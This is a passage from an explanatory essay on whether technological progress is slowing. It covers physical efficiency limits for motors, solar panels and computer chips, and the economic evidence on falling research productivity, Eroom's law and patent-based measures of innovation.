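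The table compares these machines with computer chips. The figures for motors are from Murphy, and those for chips are from *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023). Unlike the other figures, those for chips refer to the practical limit of the present type of chip.

| Technology | Current performance | Limit | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 80–90% | 100% (conservation of energy) | 1.1–1.25 |
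| Gas turbines and other combustion engines, 2019 | 50–60% | 80% (Carnot) | 1.3–1.6 |
| Wind turbines, 2019 | 45% | 59% (Betz) | 1.3 |
| Silicon solar panels, 2026 record | 26.4% | 33.7% (Shockley–Queisser) | 1.3 |
| Ordinary silicon solar cells | 22–24% | 33.7% (Shockley–Queisser) | 1.4–1.5 |
| Heat pumps, 10°C difference | about 4 | about 29 (Carnot) | about 7 |
| AI chips, 16-bit operations per joule | 1.4 trillion | about 290 trillion (present type of chip) | about 200 |

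The view that physical limits are near is correct for motors, engines, turbines and solar panels. Nobody will build a motor or a wind turbine ten times as efficient as today's. If efficiency can still rise by a factor of 1.3, improvement of 2.3 percent a year would reach the limit in less than 12 years.

But buyers often care more about a machine's price than its efficiency. According to Max Roser's figures, the price of a solar module per watt fell by a factor of almost 280 between 1976 and 2019. Raising efficiency from 10 percent to the Shockley–Queisser limit would have cut the price by a factor of only 3.4, so most of the fall came from making modules more cheaply. Mills accepts that manufacturers will keep cutting costs as they gain experience, but he expects the savings to be too small for wind and solar power to replace oil and gas. His forecast depends on manufacturing and markets,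 so the physics of solar cells can't show whether it is right.

Physical limits on energy efficiency probably explain little of the slowdown in TFP growth. Suppose energy makes up 6 percent of an economy's costs. If every machine became a third more efficient, it would need a quarter less energy, and the economy would make a one-time saving of 1.5 percent of its costs. In Gordon's figures, annual TFP growth was about 1.25 percentage points lower after 1970, so over a few decades the slowdown reduced output by far more than this saving. The calculation leaves out things that better engines make possible and cheap fuel alone does not, such as aircraft. Even so, the economy had many ways to grow after 1970 that did not depend on more efficient motors.

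### Computer chips

Chips have the most room to improve of any technology in the table, but they also provide the best evidence that a limit has already slowed an important technology. Until the early 2000s, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, depended on lowering the voltage with each generation.

A chip's power use is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance (the charge its parts store per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes each second. Suppose each transistor shrinks to 0.7 times its former length and width, halving its area. Under Dennard scaling, C and V also fall to 0.7 times their old values, while f rises by a factor of 1/0.7. Power per transistor falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43, or about half, so twice as many transistors fit in the same space and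 produce the same heat as before. If the voltage stays the same, power per transistor doesn't fall, and the same area gives off twice the heat.

The voltage stopped falling because the insulating layer inside each transistor had become only a few atoms thick, and thinner layers let too much current leak through. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) dates the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004. That year Intel abandoned a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling. Industry forecasters had expected clock speeds of 10 gigahertz from a generation of chips that ran at 3 to 4. Manufacturers turned to processors with several slower cores, which save power but speed up a program only if it can split its work among them.

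Energy efficiency kept improving, but more slowly. According to research that Ho and colleagues cite, the number of calculations per joule doubled every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and has doubled every 2.7 years since. Annual growth fell from 59 percent to 29 percent.

Vinding finds the same pattern in supercomputers. The TOP500 project ranks the 500 fastest twice a year, using results that owners submit from a standard test. By his account, growth in the speed of the 500th machine began to slow around 2010, and growth at the top of the list around 2013. Eventually the combined speed of all 500 was lower than the old trend had predicted for the fastest one alone. TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) places the slowdown a little earlier, reporting that the 500th machine's speed grew 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 but only 55 percent a year after that.

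Growth has slowed again since then. The 500th machine on the TOP500 list performed 96.6 trillion calculations a second in 2013 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2013) and 2,660 trillion in 2026 (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), a gain of 29 percent a year. Over the same 13 years, the total for the whole list rose from 223 quadrillion to 18,740 quadrillion, a gain of 41 percent a year. If the 500th machine had improved by 90 percent a year since 2013, it would now be about 150 times faster than it is. The November 2026 list has only 27 new machines, which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever recorded.

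Part of this slowdown comes from money and from who submits results. The ranking covers only machines that "happened to submit benchmark results", according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), and many of the largest AI computers belong to companies that don't submit any. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 AI systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. The fastest system they knew of belonged to the company xAI. The largest public machine, El Capitan in California, had only 22 percent of its performance.

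Companies achieved this growth largely by buying more hardware. The number of chips in a leading system grew 1.6-fold a year, as did the performance of each chip. Hardware cost and power demand both roughly doubled every year, while performance per watt improved only 1.34-fold, close to the rate for supercomputers in general. The slowdown that followed the end of Dennard scaling therefore affected these chips too, and investors paid for more hardware to compensate. If the trend continued, the largest system in 2030 would need nine gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors.

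The energy efficiency of conventional scientific computing has nearly stopped improving. TOP500's test uses 64-bit arithmetic, which represents each number with 64 binary digits. According to figures that Pilz and colleagues cite, the most efficient machine performed 4.5 billion of these calculations a second per watt in 2013 and 65 billion in 2023, a rise of about 31 percent a year. By June 2026, TOP500's record was 73 billion, which works out to only 4 percent a year since 2023.

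Designers' priorities probably explain part of the slowdown in 64-bit performance. AI programs work well with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, and chipmakers now design their chips mainly for AI. On a test that allows lower precision but corrects the final answer to the usual accuracy, El Capitan ran 9.6 times faster than on the standard test. The same comparison showed a 24-fold speedup for a SoftBank machine with newer Nvidia chips. Chips judged only by 64-bit performance would therefore seem close to a limit, even though they are improving rapidly for AI.

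How much further chips can improve depends on which limit applies. In 1961 Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Switching a logic gate today takes between 10⁻¹⁶ and 10⁻¹³ joules, which is at least 35,000 times the Landauer limit.

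Ho and colleagues, who worked at Epoch AI, argue that ordinary chips will stop well before that. A switch that used only the Landauer minimum would flip at random from the jostling of its own atoms, and making it reliable takes 10 to 100 times more energy. Chips also spend energy on charging the wires that carry signals between transistors. The energy for one operation is therefore

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

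where Q is the energy per switch, N the number of switches (and of wires to charge), C the capacitance per unit length of wire, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage.

The researchers gave each quantity a range, from today's values or industry forecasts to the best they thought possible. For example, an operation on 4-bit numbers might need 30 to 3,000 switches, and the voltage might be 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Energy use rises with the square of the voltage, so the low end of that range uses 36 times less energy than the high end. Wires are less promising. Their capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, and the researchers allowed for a tenfold improvement at most.

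A computer simulation then drew values at random from these ranges many times. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Multiplying 16-bit numbers takes about 16 times as much energy, which lowers the figure to 2.9 × 10¹⁴. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so efficiency could improve by a factor of about 207. Because the inputs are so uncertain, Ho and colleagues give a range of 50 to 1,000 for this factor.

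A factor of 207 is 7.7 doublings, which at 2.7 years each would last about 20 years from 2023, or 15 to 27 years over the full range. AI chips have improved somewhat faster. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that efficiency doubles every two years, and at 40 percent a year the headroom would run out in about 16 years.

The current type of chip could therefore run into a serious limit around 2040. The limit would matter more as chips became cheaper. When Ho and colleagues wrote, an H100 cost about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years, so energy was a small part of the cost of computing. If the price of the chip fell a hundredfold, electricity would become the main expense, and improving energy efficiency would be the main way to reduce the cost of computing.

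### Loose limits and new designs

Denkenberger replied to Vinding that motors and pumps were unrepresentative examples. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who was writing a book about the ultimate limits of technology and had found that most processes are far from them. A typical field of crops turns about 0.1 percent of the energy in sunlight into food, and raising animals on the crops is about ten times less efficient. Crushing rock, which mines do on an enormous scale, is about 1 percent efficient. Vinding answered that he had not meant his examples to be representative, and added that signals have travelled around the world at close to the speed of light, which they cannot exceed, for many decades.

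Denkenberger's percentages overstate what engineers could gain, since a crop's maximum efficiency is well below 100 percent. Plants can't use much of the light that falls on them, and they need some of the energy they capture to stay alive. But if rock crushing or farming improves slowly, physical limits are unlikely to be the reason. Sandberg's list and Vinding's are both accurate, and one technology's room for improvement is a poor guide to another's.

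Denkenberger estimated that ordinary chips could become about 100,000 times more efficient, far above the figure of 207. His estimate is roughly the gap between today's chips and the Landauer limit, which does not account for wires or the energy needed for reliability. He also expected much larger gains from reversible computing, in which a machine never erases information and so is not bound by the Landauer limit. Ho and colleagues excluded reversible designs from their estimate, along with chips that compute with light or continuously varying signals.

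Markov was less hopeful about reversible machines. Researchers had built superconducting circuits that ran at four degrees above absolute zero and used less energy than the Landauer limit, but the circuits did not seem to work at large sizes. He judged them no more practical than conventional superconducting circuits or refrigerated low-power chips.

Markov's main argument was that limits differ in how tightly they constrain engineers. Lloyd's limit is so loose that a chip designer can ignore it. Markov puts it 150 years away rather than 250, but in 2014 the industry's own forecasters gave Moore's law only another 10 to 20 years, for reasons of engineering and cost. A limit is useful if today's machines come close to it, and Markov found few that were both close and firm.

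One physical limit is the time signals take to travel. Adding processors speeds up a calculation only if they can exchange results, and as their number grows, some of them must be farther apart. For a calculation with T steps, the time needed on a flat chip grows at least as fast as the cube root of T, however many processors the chip has. In a solid block of processors, it grows at least as fast as the fourth root. Leaving aside constant factors, a trillion steps would take at least 10,000 units of time on a flat chip and 1,000 in a block. Stacking chips in layers helps, but much less than the number of extra transistors would suggest.

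Other limits turned out to depend on assumptions that engineers could change. Manufacturers print circuits on silicon with laser light, and a lens can't focus light to a point much smaller than its wavelength. With the 193-nanometre lasers in common use, the smallest printable feature should have been about 69 nanometres. Engineers got around this by distorting the pattern they shone through the lens, so that the blur would produce the shape they wanted. They used the same lasers to make several more generations of chips, down to the one the industry labels 14 nanometres.

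Solar cells are a more recent example. The Shockley–Queisser limit applies to a cell with one light-absorbing material. A tandem cell stacks two. The upper layer captures the high-energy photons and lets the rest through to the lower one, so less energy is wasted and the limit rises to about 43 percent. In July 2026 the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced a cell of silicon and perovskite, a cheap crystalline material, that was 35.5 percent efficient, as pv Europe reported. According to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*, the company's record in November 2023 was 33.9 percent, which was already just above the limit for a single layer.

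These are laboratory results for small cells. The best large tandem panel in pv magazine's list is 29.4 percent efficient, three percentage points more than the best silicon panel. Tandem designs also have an efficiency limit, which is only 1.3 times the old one. Adding more layers would raise the limit further, but by less each time. Even an impossible panel that turned all sunlight into electricity would produce less than four times as much as the best silicon panel does now.

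## The view that new ideas are getting harder to find

Some economists think that progress slows, or costs more, because researchers make the easier discoveries first. On this view, an industry can be far from any physical limit and still need more scientists for each advance. The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, which appeared as a working paper in 2017 and in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. The published version kept the main results, but its abstract omits the working paper's statement that growth had continued because research effort rose enough to offset falling research productivity. The figures below come from the working paper.

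### The test

Bloom and his co-authors start from an equation that splits growth into two parts:

growth = research productivity × effective researchers

Suppose 1,000 effective researchers improve a technology by 2 percent a year. If the same rate of improvement later takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

The null hypothesis is that research productivity stays constant, as many models of economic growth assume. If so, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever, and doubling their number would double the growth rate.

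*Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, an essay in Clancy's newsletter What's New Under the Sun, explains why a fixed number of people could be expected to achieve this much. The models rest only on the assumption that a fixed amount of real spending brings a fixed absolute gain. As the economy grows, the spending behind each researcher grows too and buys faster computers and better instruments, so the same number of people should make larger and larger absolute gains.

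Economists had known since the 1990s that American research effort was rising much faster than growth. Those who held that research productivity was constant answered that the economy also had more products to improve. If 100 researchers work on 10 products and, later, 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product still has 10 researchers and should improve at the same rate. Comparing the total number of researchers with growth would then wrongly suggest that research productivity had fallen. To check this, Bloom and his co-authors counted the researchers working on particular products.

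### The results

| Area | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 5.3-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 7.3-fold | fell 5.8-fold |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.0-fold | fell 3.8-fold |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
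| Cancer, by papers | 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer, by clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 4.8-fold |
| Heart disease, by papers | 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | fell 5.3-fold |
| Heart disease, by clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Sales of listed firms | three decades from 1980 | 3.8-fold | fell 9.2-fold |
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

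For chips, the researchers added up spending at 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment. The number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, or grew about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. Research productivity fell by 6.8 percent a year. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the research effort of 2014 would have doubled the number of transistors about every six weeks.

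The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. When Bloom and his co-authors weighted each firm's research by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, effort rose eightfold. For Intel alone it rose several hundredfold, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971.

The crop figures in the table cover breeding, genetic modification and research on pesticides and weedkillers. For breeding and genetic modification alone, corn research rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 52-fold. Clancy's example of constant research effort was American agricultural research as a whole, which barely grew after 1980, but spending on corn research did grow. Some of that spending had aims other than higher yields, such as protecting plants from drought or insects. Clancy calculates in his newsletter essay that the share of corn research aimed at yields would have to have fallen by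 83 to 95 percent to explain the whole result, and he doesn't believe it fell that much.

Medical progress is harder to measure. The researchers estimated the years of life saved by multiplying together a disease's share of all deaths, the years a person loses by dying of it, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a fifth of deaths and each victim loses 10 years, a 5 percent fall in the death rate saves 0.2 × 10 × 0.05 = 0.1 years per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people.

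"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort on each disease by the number of papers or clinical trials, because reliable spending data were not available. The choice of measure makes a big difference for cancer, where research productivity fell nearly fivefold when measured by trials but hardly at all when measured by papers. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell. Each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, and with just over one in 2006.

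The data on listed firms are broader but less precise. Bloom and his co-authors treated growth in a firm's sales, stock-market value, workforce or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas. By these measures, research productivity fell by about 9 percent a year on average, though among firms they could follow for only two decades, it rose in 22 percent. They left out decades in which a firm shrank, but the decline was nearly as large when they included those firms with an assumed growth rate of 1 percent. A more serious problem is that firms' sales often grow more slowly as the firms get bigger, regardless of their research. Clancy writes that he would not find these data very convincing on their own.

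For the whole economy, the researchers compared TFP growth in each decade with investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but includes software, books and films. Research effort rose 4.3 percent a year, and research productivity fell by just over 5 percent a year, halving every 13 years. Rising effort accounts for a factor of 23 in the total 41-fold decline and slower TFP growth for the remaining factor of 1.8, so the result barely depends on whether the slowdown in TFP growth is real.

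Other countries show much the same pattern. Clancy's essay describes a study by Boeing and Hünermund, who found a similar decline among German firms and a much steeper one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found falling research productivity in manufacturing in Japan, France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 1996 and 2015. Their results for information services were mixed, with research productivity rising in Germany.

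### A model with falling returns

Charles Jones and others had proposed a model in which research gets harder as technology advances. Bloom and his co-authors write it as

growth = αSA^(−β)

where A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers, α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. Research productivity is αA^(−β), so whenever A rises by 1 percent, research productivity falls by about β percent. If β is zero, the null hypothesis holds.

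The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. For chips this is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. Each doubling of the transistor count multiplies the effort needed for the next one by 2^0.19, an increase of about 14 percent. Transistor counts doubled more than 20 times in half a century of Moore's law, and a 14 percent increase at each doubling compounds to the 18-fold rise.

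The estimate for the whole economy is 3.4. Once TFP has doubled, keeping the same percentage growth takes 2^3.4, or nearly 11 times, as many researchers. The estimate for corn is higher, at 4.5 or 7.2 depending on which research is counted. By this measure, chips have been unusually easy to improve. Research productivity for chips fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and companies kept funding the research because better chips had so many uses.

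β also helps with the dispute over absolute and proportional progress. If β is 1, growth is αS/A, and the absolute gain each year is αS, which depends only on the number of researchers. Constant effort then produces a straight line, as in Philippon's additive model. Below 1, the same effort brings larger and larger absolute gains. Above 1, even the absolute gains shrink.

Steady growth requires SA^(−β) to stay constant, where S is research effort and A is the level of technology, so research effort must grow β times as fast as technology. If research effort grows by 4.3 percent a year and β is 3.4, technology can grow by about 1.3 percent a year.

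### Why research might get harder

Charles Jones compares ideas to fish in a pond. According to a book excerpt in Salon (2021), the easy ones have all been caught, so people who come later must look for those that are harder to catch. Isolating oxygen, for example, was a great discovery that nobody can make again. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many other sources of ideas there are.

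The economist Benjamin Jones argues that scientists face a growing "burden of knowledge", because they have to learn what others have found before they can add to a field, and there is more to learn every year. They must either study for longer or specialise more narrowly and work in teams. Jones found that the age at which inventors first patented something had risen and that research teams had grown.

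Data on prizes and reputations also suggest that new ideas are getting harder to find. Clancy calculates that nearly 90 percent of science Nobels before the 1970s went to discoveries published in the previous 20 years, compared with about half today. He also describes a study in which Cauwels and Sornette counted the scientists named in two reference works and found that their number relative to the population rose from 1750 until about 1950 and has fallen since. But the wait for a prize may have grown only because many deserving discoveries are in the queue, and fewer scientists may be named because teams now do work that might once have made one person famous.

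None of this rules out other causes. *Against the burden of knowledge* compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. In this comparison, Bloom and his co-authors' explanation is that the car gets harder to accelerate as it speeds up, but the essay argues that many other faults would also make it burn more fuel for the same acceleration. Bloom and his co-authors themselves mention that established firms may spend more on research that protects their market position, and that cuts in basic research may have left companies with less to build on. Fort and colleagues, who found that patents per unit of research have risen, also look for a cause other than ideas getting harder to find.

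Researchers may also duplicate one another's work. If doubling their number less than doubles the flow of ideas, part of the measured decline in research productivity comes from this duplication and would disappear if effort fell. Bloom and his co-authors checked this by raising the number of researchers to the power of 0.75, so that doubling it raises output by only 68 percent. Research productivity still fell by 4.1 percent a year in the whole economy and by 5.1 percent a year in chips.

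The remedy depends on the cause. Better teaching or better tools for searching the literature could reduce the burden of knowledge on new researchers, and a change in funding could restore basic research. If the easy discoveries in a field have run out, reform can do less, and researchers would do better to look for a new field.

### Eroom's law

Drug research provides one of the longest records of falling returns. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his co-authors reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950 (Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises their paper). That rate amounts to about a hundredfold fall between 1950 and 2010. They called the trend Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

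The tools of drug research improved greatly over the same 60 years. In an essay for the OECD, Scannell lists DNA sequencing, automated screening of chemicals and computer-aided design among the methods that became widespread or orders of magnitude cheaper. If a lack of these tools had been the main obstacle, drugs should have become cheaper to find.

The decline in the productivity of drug research stopped, at least for a while, around 2010. By Bloom and his co-authors' count of new drugs, productivity was an eleventh of its 1970 level in 2007 but had recovered to a fifth by 2014. *The endless frontier?* links the improvement in cancer research to biological markers that help doctors pick the patients most likely to benefit from a drug. In 2025 the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved 46 novel drugs, compared with an average of 38 a year since 2007.

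The number of approvals exaggerates the recovery, because new drugs now tend to treat fewer people and a drug for a few thousand patients counts the same as one for millions. Half of the 46 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as those affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans.

Drug development costs have kept rising. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the average cost of developing a drug at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025, for the companies it follows. The cost rose 2.2-fold, compared with the 3.2-fold rise expected under Eroom's law. The companies' expected return on research recovered to 7.0 percent in 2025, but it would have been 2.9 percent without GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) gives a higher cost of more than $3.5 billion per novel drug. It covers the 200 largest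 drug companies and over 80,000 clinical trials from 2012 to 2023, and describes the recent period as a stabilisation after five decades of decline. On this evidence, Eroom's law has weakened since 2010, but drug research has recovered very little of the earlier hundredfold loss.

### Guzey and Rischel's objections

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed criticism of Bloom and his co-authors in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They argue that much progress consists of creating new kinds of technology. A study of mechanical gears or vacuum tubes would also have found diminishing returns but missed the transistor. Research could get harder within every field while new fields make discovery easier overall.

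Bloom largely agrees, telling Tyler Cowen in an interview that individual fields obviously slow down and that the open question is whether enough new ones appear to make up for it. The study has some evidence on this question. Its health figures count lives saved by any means, including new kinds of treatment, and a firm's sales can grow through new products as well as improved ones. TFP is the broadest test, since it should rise when a new industry makes the economy more productive.

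Guzey and colleagues reply that TFP is too poor a measure to settle the question. American TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields grew by 16 percent and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although its income per person had doubled. Free services such as Wikipedia can reduce measured output by replacing products that people used to buy.

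These examples show that TFP is unreliable over a decade, or for comparing countries. They do less to weaken the evidence for a 41-fold decline in research productivity over 70 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, true TFP growth at the end of the period would have to have been 41 times the measured rate, or 41 percent a year if the measured rate was 1 percent. No estimate of the value of free online services implies growth close to that.

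Another objection is to Bloom and his co-authors' definition of an idea as something that raises performance by a fixed percentage. Guzey and colleagues point out that if an idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, chip research became about 64,000 times more productive between 1971 and 2014. They also find the definitions inconsistent, because Bloom's team measures gains in crop yields as percentages but gains in life expectancy in years.

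For chips the objection is correct, and it follows from a β below 1. It changes much less elsewhere. Corn yields roughly doubled over the period, so the 12-fold decline becomes about sixfold when measured in bushels per researcher. TFP nearly tripled, so the 41-fold decline for the economy becomes about 14-fold. In a reply that Guzey and colleagues published with their essay, Bloom and his co-authors argued similarly that if even linear progress takes exponentially growing research, exponential progress must certainly be getting harder. They had already conceded in the working paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

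Guzey and colleagues also tried to show that the chip result is fragile. They began with the eightfold rise in effort that Bloom and colleagues get from patents. They halved it, assuming that chip companies now work on twice as many uses for semiconductors, then divided it by four because the most talented engineers may have moved to software, which leaves no increase. Finally, they supposed that research is twice as hard in older, more bureaucratic companies, which would mean that ideas had become easier to find.

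They call this a hypothetical exercise and think it very unlikely that the research needed to double the number of transistors stayed constant. The argument depends mostly on the assumption about talent, which has little evidence behind it. The assumption about bureaucracy differs because it accepts that researchers achieve less and blames their employers. Bloom and his co-authors asked in their reply whether anyone really believed that the same number of equally good researchers was working on Moore's law in 1975 and 2005.

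### What both sides accept

Clancy reviewed the debate and found considerable agreement that, with few exceptions, constant percentage improvement has taken more and more research effort. Critics dispute whether constant percentage improvement is the right standard, and whether the rising effort means that ideas themselves are harder to find, since nobody knows how to count ideas. Even Paul Romer, who won a Nobel Prize for a model in which research productivity is constant, said in 2018 that Charles Jones was right about the need for some kind of diminishing returns.

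There is no such agreement on the causes. Clancy writes that each proportional gain may be inherently harder than the last, or that changes in scientific institutions may be to blame. He mentions companies' move away from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce and the growing importance of citations to a scientist's career.

Falling research productivity is also compatible with rapid progress. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* argues that readers outside economics have often misunderstood Bloom and his co-authors on this point. Chips made some of the fastest sustained progress of any technology for more than 40 years, despite one of the sharper declines in research productivity.

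### Falling returns far from a physical limit

Falling returns are poor evidence of a physical limit. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip was already getting more expensive in the 1970s, when engineers had decades of miniaturisation ahead of them. Drug research became a hundred times less productive, although no known law of physics limits the number of useful drugs.

In this model, growth slows towards zero if the number of researchers is fixed, but technology keeps improving and can eventually reach any level. Multiplying growth by (1 − A/L), as in the logistic curve, adds a ceiling L. Growth then falls to zero as the level of technology, A, approaches L, and no number of researchers can restore it. If extra effort can still maintain the old rate of improvement, as it did for transistors until at least 2014, the ceiling is probably not yet the main constraint. This test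 is imperfect because a large enough increase in effort could hide the first effects of a limit.

### The future supply of researchers

Research effort cannot keep growing forever at its past rate. It is measured as spending divided by wages, so it rises only if the workforce grows or research takes a larger share of the economy. That share has a maximum, and workforces in many rich countries are growing slowly or shrinking. Bloom and his co-authors warn that slower growth in research could slow the whole economy, and think it may have contributed to the weak productivity growth of the early twenty-first century.

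Their model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose β is 3.4, technology is growing by 1.3 percent a year, and the number of researchers stops rising. After t years, growth will have fallen to

1.3 percent / (1 + 0.044t)

where 0.044 is β times the initial growth rate. Growth halves in about 23 years. Over a century, technology improves by about 64 percent, whereas steady growth of 1.3 percent would have raised it to 3.6 times its starting level.

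If research effort grew by 0.5 percent a year instead, technology would eventually grow by 0.5/3.4, or about 0.15 percent a year. These figures depend heavily on β, which is uncertain because both TFP and research effort are hard to measure. With a β of 1.7, growth would still end up at only 0.3 percent.

Training many more scientists in countries that have few could delay the slowdown, because American firms can use discoveries made anywhere. AI could also delay it by adding to research effort without adding people. Without these additions, the model implies that growth will slow even if every technology remains far from its physical limits.

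## The view that markets, regulation and funding hold technology back

New ideas raise productivity only if firms turn them into products that people buy. Hybrid corn out-yielded older varieties for years before most farmers switched to it. An essay in Asterisk argues that failures of this kind now explain slow growth better than a shortage of ideas. On this view, researchers are as inventive as ever, but markets have become worse at rewarding the firms with the best technology. Other writers blame regulators, entrenched institutions or the way governments fund science. Any of these could slow progress in a technology that is far from any physical limit.

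### Patents and growth since 1977

Bloom and his co-authors infer the number of new ideas from growth, so they cannot tell whether there were fewer ideas or whether some never reached the market. Fort and colleagues separate these possibilities by studying how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021, and took research spending from government surveys.

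By the mid-2010s, firms were getting about 1.5 times as many patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research as in the late 1970s, but among listed companies this ratio was lower at the end of the period than at the start. Many earlier studies relied on listed companies or manufacturers, whose shares of patents have shrunk. Manufacturers' share fell from over 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s.

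Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given firm's patenting changes when it spends more on research. A 10 percent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in 1977–81 and 4.6 percent more in 2012–16. At those rates, a firm that doubled its research spending would have gained about 20 percent more patents in the first period and 39 percent more in the last. Firms still face diminishing returns, but less severe ones than before.

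One result points the other way. The researchers used 18 combinations of data and measures to test whether firms' average number of patents for a given amount of research had fallen over time. Only two showed a clear long-run decline, but one of these used the most direct measures, research spending and patents granted. In that combination, patents grew much more slowly than the rise in spending alone would predict.

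Growth in patents is still associated with growth in sales per worker. In 1977–82, firms whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. The table divides the sales growth of patenting firms, which are under 1 percent of all firms, into the parts that Fort and colleagues' model attributes to patents, employment and everything else, which includes firms' size and age and the state of the economy.

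| Period | Sales growth, percentage points | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–1987 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–1992 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed between 1 and 4 points in every period, while the contribution of everything else turned negative after 2007. Fort and colleagues therefore conclude that growth, not ideas, has become harder to find.

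But the decline depends on the starting point. Everything else took 15 points off growth in 1977–82, when the United States had two recessions. The peak in 1987–92 is partly an artefact, because the Census Bureau's data on the sales of financial firms begin in 1992. When the researchers used sales per worker instead, growth after allowing for patents rose until the early 1990s and then fell to about its 1977–82 level. The study is therefore evidence of a decline since the 1990s, but it can't explain the slowdown that Gordon dates to around 1970, before the data begin.

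### Breakthrough patents

A simple count of patents gives a trivial one the same weight as a major invention. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run*, Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2020) looked for the major ones by comparing the text of more than nine million US patents. They reasoned that the text of an important patent should differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones.

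Kelly and colleagues' program gives a term in a patent more weight if it appears often in that patent and rarely in earlier ones. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current". Tens of thousands of later patents also use it, so a standard program would treat the phrase as common and ignore it. Their program avoids this by counting only patents that came before Tesla's.

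The program then scores the similarity of each pair of patents from 0, for no terms in common, to 1, for the same terms in the same proportions. A patent's importance is

importance = FS / BS

where FS is the sum of its similarities to patents filed in a set number of years after it, and BS is the sum for patents filed in the five years before it. If both sums are 60, the patent scores 1 and probably belongs to an established field. If FS is 60 but BS is only 20, it scores 3. Fort and colleagues count a patent as a breakthrough if its score, adjusted for the average in its year, is in the top 5 percent of all patents since 1836.

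Kelly and colleagues tested the method on about 250 historically important patents, which ranked higher than 74 percent of all patents on average. It failed badly on some, ranking Morse code and pasteurisation in the bottom fifth. *Patent Text and Long-Run Innovation Dynamics* (2024) reports that modern language models measure the similarity of patents much better than traditional methods of weighting words, so a newer program might identify different breakthroughs.

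Fort and colleagues found that, by this measure, breakthroughs per research dollar rose during the computer and internet boom and then fell sharply, but around 2010 they were still above their 1970s level. They suggest that a new field brings a burst of ideas that fades as the field matures. This fits Bloom and colleagues' evidence of falling returns within individual technologies.

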